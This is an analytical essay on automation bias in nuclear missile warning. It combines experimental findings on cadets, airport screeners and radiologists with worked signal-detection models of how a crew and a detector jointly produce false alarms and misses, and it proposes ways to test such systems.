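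Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of all trials, including those where the AI was right, compared with 9.0% for the survey respondents. In trials where the advice was wrong, the rates were 8.3% and 18.2% after adjusting for differences such as age and knowledge of AI.

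The comparison has some weaknesses. In the untimed practice rounds, the cadets got 77% of aircraft right, while the public got 52%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing, so the public had good reason to take advice. The adjusted rates allow for practice scores, but the public also took part three years before the cadets, when AI chatbots were not yet common. The researchers do not claim to have shown that military training caused the difference.

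They also report that both groups showed much more algorithm aversion, the rejection of correct advice, at 44.4% of trials for cadets and 45.1% for the public. These figures are probably too high. The trial counts match the total number of easy rounds with AI advice, and only about half of those rounds would have had correct advice. The percentages would then mean people rejected about nine in ten correct suggestions. More likely, the count includes many people who had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it. The researchers acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

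The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the source of the advice was described as having "undergone extensive testing and training" as when it was described as still being tested. The description made almost no difference to the comparison group. Paying attention to testing is sensible, and the researchers see it as a sign of well-calibrated trust. But the experimenters randomized the accuracy of the advice separately from the description, so the source described as extensively tested was no more accurate. People who take such labels seriously are also more exposed to a supplier's exaggerated claims.

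The experiment could not measure errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine gave no warning, as when a crew misses an attack that the detector did not report. It also tested cadets rather than warning officers. Kahn and colleagues call their results the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. None of the experiments described in this section used a missile-warning crew, though governments may have tested such crews without publishing the results.

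### Time pressure and training

Participants in the aircraft experiment had 10 seconds for each identification in the easier rounds and 7 in the harder ones. In the full survey, people changed their answers after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. This fits the idea that people under pressure depend more on machines, but the harder rounds also hid more of the aircraft and always came after the easier ones, so the effect of time alone is unknown.

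In real air-defense accidents, crews have trusted automated systems both too much and too little. Horowitz and Kahn describe two incidents in 2003 in which the Patriot missile system's automated tracking and identification failed, contributing to three deaths, partly because crews followed established practice and accepted the automated settings. Kahn and colleagues cite the opposite error in 1988, when the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. In their account, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected its output under extreme stress.

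Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, applies these ideas to nuclear early warning. He expects militaries to trust a new technology too much at first, then too little after it disappoints them, and finally about as much as it deserves. This is a conceptual model, and he says there is not yet enough evidence to judge how AI will affect nuclear risk. An AI that detected launches sooner could give officers more time to think, but only if their commanders did not then demand faster decisions.

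Horowitz also suggests that slightly too little trust might be useful in missile-attack detection, as a hedge against automation bias. Crews would then be less likely to act on a false alarm but more likely to dismiss a real one. Knowing which scores are unreliable would help them more than distrusting every score.

He recommends training operators and senior officials in what algorithms can and cannot do. But a good detector can itself encourage carelessness. A review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation-bias errors with aids that were always highly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. A crew that practices only with a working detector would therefore be poorly prepared for its failures. Exercises should include high-confidence false alarms and missed attacks, and reveal the outcome afterwards, so that the crew experiences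 errors it would almost never meet on watch.

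## What false alarm and miss rates the crew and detector achieve together

A missile warning passes through a detector and a crew before it reaches a commander, so the commander needs to know their combined false alarm and miss rates. The detector's own rates are not enough to calculate these, because crews respond differently to the same alarm. A model with invented figures shows how much the crew's response can change the combined rates, and measurements from other fields, mainly airport screening, show how real people compare with the model.

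### Three crews with the same detector

Suppose a detector grades every event "high" or "low", giving "high" to 90% of attacks and 0.1% of other events. The crew has its own evidence, such as launch notices or a radar track. This evidence has a sensitivity (d′) of 2, so its strength averages 0 for other events and 2 for attacks. For now, the crew's errors are independent of the detector's.

Suppose a crew that checks the detector uses a criterion of 0.5 after "high" and 4 after "low". The crew can then detect an attack after either grade, so the joint hit rate is a sum:

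joint hit rate = P(high | attack) × P(evidence > 0.5 | attack) + P(low | attack) × P(evidence > 4 | attack)

The evidence exceeds 0.5 in 93.3% of attacks and 4 in 2.3% of them. The joint hit rate is therefore

0.9 × 0.933 + 0.1 × 0.023 = 0.840 + 0.002 = 0.842

The joint false alarm rate has the same form. For other events, the evidence exceeds 0.5 in 30.9% of cases and 4 in 0.0032%:

0.001 × 0.309 + 0.999 × 0.000032 = 0.00031 + 0.00003 = 0.00034

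Together, the checking crew and its detector detect about 84% of attacks, with a false alarm rate of about 0.00034. The crew's check removes two-thirds of the detector's false alarms but lowers the detection rate by six percentage points.

An accepting crew declares an attack after every "high" and never after "low", so its joint rates are the detector's own, a 90% hit rate and a 0.001 false alarm rate. If the checking crew began to overrely on the detector in this way, its miss rate would fall from 16% to 10% and its false alarm rate would triple.

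A crew that distrusts the detector, perhaps after many false alarms, might raise its criterion after "high" to 2. Half of all attacks produce evidence above 2, so the joint hit rate falls to 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.002, or about 45%. The joint false alarm rate falls to 0.001 × 0.023 + 0.00003, or about 0.00005. The detector is the same in all three cases, so its supplier could truthfully quote a 90% hit rate to a commander whose crew misses more than half of all attacks.

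The next table converts the false alarm rates into waiting times, assuming 255 harmless events a year, which is the number of possible threats NORAD evaluated in 1983. The last two rows cover a change in conditions described below.

| Crew | Joint hit rate | Joint false alarm rate | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking | 84% | 0.00034 | 12 years |
| Accepting | 90% | 0.001 | 4 years |
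| Distrustful | 45% | 0.00005 | 72 years |
| Checking, after the change | 84% | 0.0031 | 15 months |
| Accepting, after the change | 90% | 0.01 | 5 months |

Compared with the checking crew, the accepting crew detects about six more attacks in every 100 but adds 66 false alarms in every 100,000 other events. At a base rate of one in a million, accepting is worthwhile only if a missed attack is more than about 11,000 times as bad as a false alarm. At a base rate of one in 1,000, the required ratio drops to about 11. A ratio in the thousands is plausible if a declaration only starts a conference, but not if it could lead directly to a launch.

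The checking crew gives the detector slightly too little weight. "High" has a likelihood ratio of 900, which is 9,000 times the ratio of about 0.1 for "low". With a d′ of 2, an ideal crew would therefore set its two criteria ln(9,000) / 2 = 4.55 apart, but this crew sets them 3.5 apart. The mistake matters little here, because criteria of 0.41 and 4.96 would give the same false alarm rate and raise the hit rate only from 84% to 85%.

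### When the display stays the same

Now suppose that a new sensor or an unusual fire season makes the detector give "high" to 1% of other events instead of 0.1%. It still gives "high" to 90% of attacks, and the display looks the same. The checking crew keeps its criteria, so its joint false alarm rate rises to

0.01 × 0.309 + 0.99 × 0.000032 = 0.0031

The accepting crew's false alarm rate rises to 0.01. Checking still removes about two-thirds of the detector's false alarms, but both crews now raise nine or ten times as many as before.

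If the crew knew that the likelihood ratio of "high" had fallen from 900 to 90, it should require ten times as much evidence of its own, which means raising its criterion by ln(10) / 2 = 1.15, from 0.5 to 1.65. This would return the joint false alarm rate to about 0.0005 but lower the hit rate to 58%. An accurate display would let the crew choose which error to reduce, but it could not avoid both.

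A miscalibrated score can do harm even if the detector discriminates as well as before, because it moves the crew's criterion. Suppose that, in the original conditions, the display overstates the odds of an attack tenfold and the crew believes it. The crew lowers its criterion after "high" from 0.5 to −0.65, which gives a joint hit rate of 90% and a joint false alarm rate of 0.0008. The crew still looks at its own evidence every time, but it behaves almost like the accepting crew. If the display understated the odds tenfold, the criterion would rise to 1.65, the joint hit rate would be 58%, and the joint false alarm rate would be 0.00008.

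Radiologists face a similar risk when AI software changes. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) quotes an editorial in which the radiologist Paola Clauser warns that even experienced readers of mammograms might overlook a change in performance after an update to the AI or the mammography machine. She recommends that hospitals regularly test their AI on their own representative sets of cases. A warning center could likewise test its detector on a representative set of launches after every change of sensor or software.

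### Errors with a shared cause

The checking crew removes most of the detector's false alarms because those events usually look harmless in the crew's own evidence. That may no longer be true if the crew and the detector see the same processed data. Suppose half of the detector's false alarms come from a fault in that data, and the fault also makes the crew's evidence look like an attack, with an average of 2 instead of 0. The crew then declares an attack in 93.3% of these cases and in 30.9% of the detector's other false alarms:

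0.001 × (0.5 × 0.933 + 0.5 × 0.309) + 0.00003 = 0.00065

| Share of the detector's false alarms that also mislead the crew | Joint false alarm rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00034 |
| 10% | 0.00040 |
| 50% | 0.00065 |
| All | 0.00096 |

In the last row, the crew's check is almost worthless, since the detector alone has a false alarm rate of 0.001.

Testers could easily overlook this problem in an ordinary test. When half of the detector's false alarms have a shared cause, the fault affects only one harmless event in 2,000, so it barely changes the crew's own average accuracy. To find it, testers would have to look at the detector's false alarms and count how many of those events also fooled the crew.

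A more general correlation worsens the joint rates similarly. If the detector's underlying score also follows a bell curve and its errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the crew's, the joint rates are about 86% and 0.0009. The crew then passes on 91% of the detector's false alarms instead of 31%. The effect is this large because the detector grades a harmless event "high" only when its error is extreme, and the crew's evidence about that event then tends to be misleading too.

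The same reasoning applies to satellites and radars. If each detects 90% of attacks and gives false alarms in 0.1% of harmless events, as before, two independent alarms raise the probability of attack from one in a million to 45%. But suppose 1% of each sensor's false alarms have a cause that sets off both sensors. Both then give false alarms in about 11 of every million harmless events instead of one, and the same pair of alarms raises the probability of attack to only 7%. So even when 99% of each sensor's false alarms have separate causes, the second alarm can be much weaker confirmation than a crew would expect.

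STRATCOM's 2011 instruction addresses a simple form of this problem. According to Hayes, sensor messages travel to the warning center by a fast path and a slower one that is more likely to survive an attack, and software deletes the second copy. If crews release two reports of the same missile under different track numbers, they must cancel one. These rules keep one event from being counted twice, but software cannot detect a shared fault as easily as a duplicate message. For theater warning, the instruction rates coverage of an area as fully operational only if two infrared satellites can view all of it. Two views help locate a missile, but a hot source that resembles a missile plume from one angle may also resemble one from the other.

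People seem poor at allowing for shared evidence. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) tested professional radiologists with and without AI predictions. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own information. If a radiologist and an AI rely on the same features of an X-ray, and those features raise the odds of a disease tenfold, their agreement still justifies only a tenfold increase, but someone who assumes independence would multiply the odds by 100.

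On average, the AI predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance, but patient information that the AI lacked did improve it. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, it is usually best to have either a person or the AI judge each case alone. Their result supports giving a warning crew information from outside the detector's data, such as launch notices. But letting the detector judge events alone would require good evidence of its accuracy, which exists for launches but not for attacks.

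### What airport screeners achieved

Some of the clearest measurements of joint error rates come from airport screening. The psychologist David Huegli led an experiment in which professional screeners looked for bombs, guns and knives hidden in electronic devices. Software marked 75% of the bombs and falsely marked 9% of the other images. One group saw the devices in separate trays, and another saw them inside packed bags, which made the task harder. Each screener had up to 15 seconds per image and knew the software's error rates.

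| | Devices in trays | Devices in bags |
|---|---|---|
| Marked bombs that screeners reported | 58% | 46% |
| Unmarked bombs that screeners reported | 40% | 18% |
| Falsely marked harmless images that screeners reported | 13% | 8% |
| Unmarked harmless images that screeners reported | 9% | 3% |

The model's formula gives a joint hit rate of 0.75 × 0.58 + 0.25 × 0.40, or about 54%, with devices in trays, and 0.75 × 0.46 + 0.25 × 0.18, or 39%, with devices in bags. Both are well below the 75% that the software achieves alone. The joint false alarm rates are about 9% with trays and 3% with bags. If the screeners with trays had reported every marked image and no others, they would have found about 20 more bombs in every 100, with about the same number of false alarms.

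These screeners resemble the model's distrustful crew, and the software's alarm seems to have affected them little. With trays, the rates in the table imply a criterion of about 1.1 after an alarm and 1.3 without one, a difference of 0.2. The odds of a bomb were about 30 times as high after an alarm as without one, so an ideal crew with the screeners' d′ of about 1.2 would have set the two criteria 2.8 apart. This comparison is rough because it uses group averages, and because some of the reports on unmarked images were probably for suspected guns or knives. But allowing for those reports is unlikely to close such a large gap.

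A later experiment had a very different result. Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, analyzed data from 99 airport screeners. The software again marked 75% of the bombs, and its false alarm rate was 7%. Together, the screeners and the software found 90 to 93% of the bombs. Even if the screeners reported every marked bomb, they must have found at least 60% of the unmarked ones. The bombs were no longer hidden in electronic devices, and trained screeners are good at recognizing wires, detonators and other bomb parts.

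The two experiments used software with almost the same error rates, but the joint hit rate ranged from 39% to 93%, probably mostly because the images differed in how difficult they were for the screeners. The equivalent for a warning crew would be the quality of its independent evidence. That evidence could be excellent for a scheduled test launch and almost absent for a submarine launch that no radar has yet detected.

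The 2025 experiment also found a kind of error that the model leaves out. In some images with a knife or gun, the software wrongly marked another part of the bag as a possible bomb. Screeners in the groups that saw these misplaced alarms had a knife detection rate about eight percentage points lower. They may have stopped searching too early because of the alarm. A missile crew could conceivably miss an attack in one region if an alarm drew its attention to another, though nobody seems to have published a test of this.

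Both experiments led to the recommendation that screeners send every marked bag for a further search and still inspect the unmarked ones. *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage* supports this, reporting that automatically acting on every alarm gave better detection than letting screeners dismiss alarms, with slightly more false alarms. Opening a bag takes little effort and is reversible. The closest equivalent in missile warning would be an automatic conference of duty officers after every alarm, with people still deciding whether there is an attack.

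Hiding unmarked events from people would be more dangerous. Zhou's experiment with simulated subway baggage, which compared on-off and graded alarms, also tested a mode that hid every image the machine classified as safe. At 70% reliability, the machine hid nine of the 30 forbidden items in each set of 100 bags, so the joint hit rate could not exceed 70%. Students in that group called the mode unacceptable, while those with a 90% reliable machine rated it highest. Hiding unmarked events would have lowered the 2025 screeners' hit rate by 15 to 18 percentage points, although hiding events graded "low" looks harmless in the invented missile model, where the crew's hit rate would fall by only 0.2 points.

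### Air traffic and air defense

The way an alert reaches people can also change how well they and the detector perform together. In the first of Wickens and Colcombe's cockpit experiments, the alert had a d′ of 1.33 whether it was spoken or visual. Student pilots reached a d′ of 2.14 in detecting conflicts when a voice announced the alert, but only 1.37 when the border of the traffic display changed color. In the second experiment, with a lower alert threshold, the difference almost disappeared (3.41 and 3.34). Because real conflicts were so common, the exact figures would not carry over to missile warning.

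There seem to be no public measurements of the hit and false alarm rates that air defense crews and their detectors achieve together. Accident reports, such as those on the Patriot and the *Vincennes*, cannot be used to calculate these rates because they leave out the many events that people and machines judged correctly.

### What a system-level test must record

To measure and explain the joint false alarm and miss rates, a test would have to record, for each event, the score on the display, the crew's judgment before and after seeing it, and what the event really was. Testers would need the score to tell whether the crew responded sensibly to it, and they would need to know what the event was to count errors as well as agreement between the crew and the detector.

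Recording the crew's judgment before they see the detector's score shows which answers they changed after seeing it. Suppose a crew recognizes 80 of 100 simulated attacks without the detector and 80 with it. The detector might have had no effect, or it might have led the crew to correct ten misses and abandon ten correct answers. These two cases call for different remedies. Neither of the airport experiments could distinguish them for individual screeners, because Huegli's earlier experiment used a different group of people as its unaided comparison and the 2025 experiment had no unaided group.

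An average can also hide an aid's harm to decisions by particular people or about particular kinds of event. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, warn that common assessment methods may miss ways that a computer aid makes decisions worse. They reanalyzed a study in which 50 professionals each read 180 mammograms with and without computer support, and estimated how the aid changed the probability of an error. The design suits warning crews because it compares the same people on the same cases.

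The crew should give both judgments as probabilities, so that testers can check the crew's calibration and see how much each score changed its judgment. The log should also include the time of each judgment, the software version, the base rate in use, and the sensors that supplied data to the detector and to the crew. The sensor list would help testers find shared causes of error. Hayes suggests that STRATCOM's ten redacted performance measures cover things such as message delays, the time needed to get confirmation from a second kind of sensor, and the warning time left before impact. Such measures are necessary, but they would not show whether a crew had followed a wrong score.

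Showing directly that the joint false alarm rate is below 0.001 would require a crew to judge about 3,000 harmless events without a false alarm. It would take less of the crew's time to run the detector on 100,000 recorded harmless events and show the crew only the 100 or so that it grades "high". In the model, the checking crew would declare an attack in about 31 of these, the accepting crew in all 100 and the distrustful crew in two. Multiplying the share that a crew declares to be attacks by the detector's false alarm rate gives most of the joint rate. Because the test uses events that the detector wrongly graded "high", it also captures errors that the crew and detector share. The rest of the joint rate comes from events graded "low" and is much harder to check, since showing that it is below 0.00003 would take about 100,000 more judgments.

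Testers would have to mix in simulated attacks so that the crew can't guess that every "high" in the test is false. But people who expect more attacks need less evidence to declare one. For a crew with a d′ of 2, the ideal criterion is 5.8 standard deviations lower if one event in ten is an attack than if one in a million is. Real crews may adjust much less than that, but an exercise with many attacks will probably still overstate the hit rate on an ordinary watch.

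Airports reduce this problem by testing screeners during normal work. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* describes software that inserts recorded images of weapons and bombs into X-rays of real luggage. Screeners rarely see real threats, so the inserted images give them feedback they would otherwise lack, and their responses are used to measure their performance. A warning center could also insert simulated attacks into ordinary shifts, but it would need to use equipment that cannot send messages to other command posts, to avoid the risk of repeating NORAD's 1979 false warning of a mass raid.
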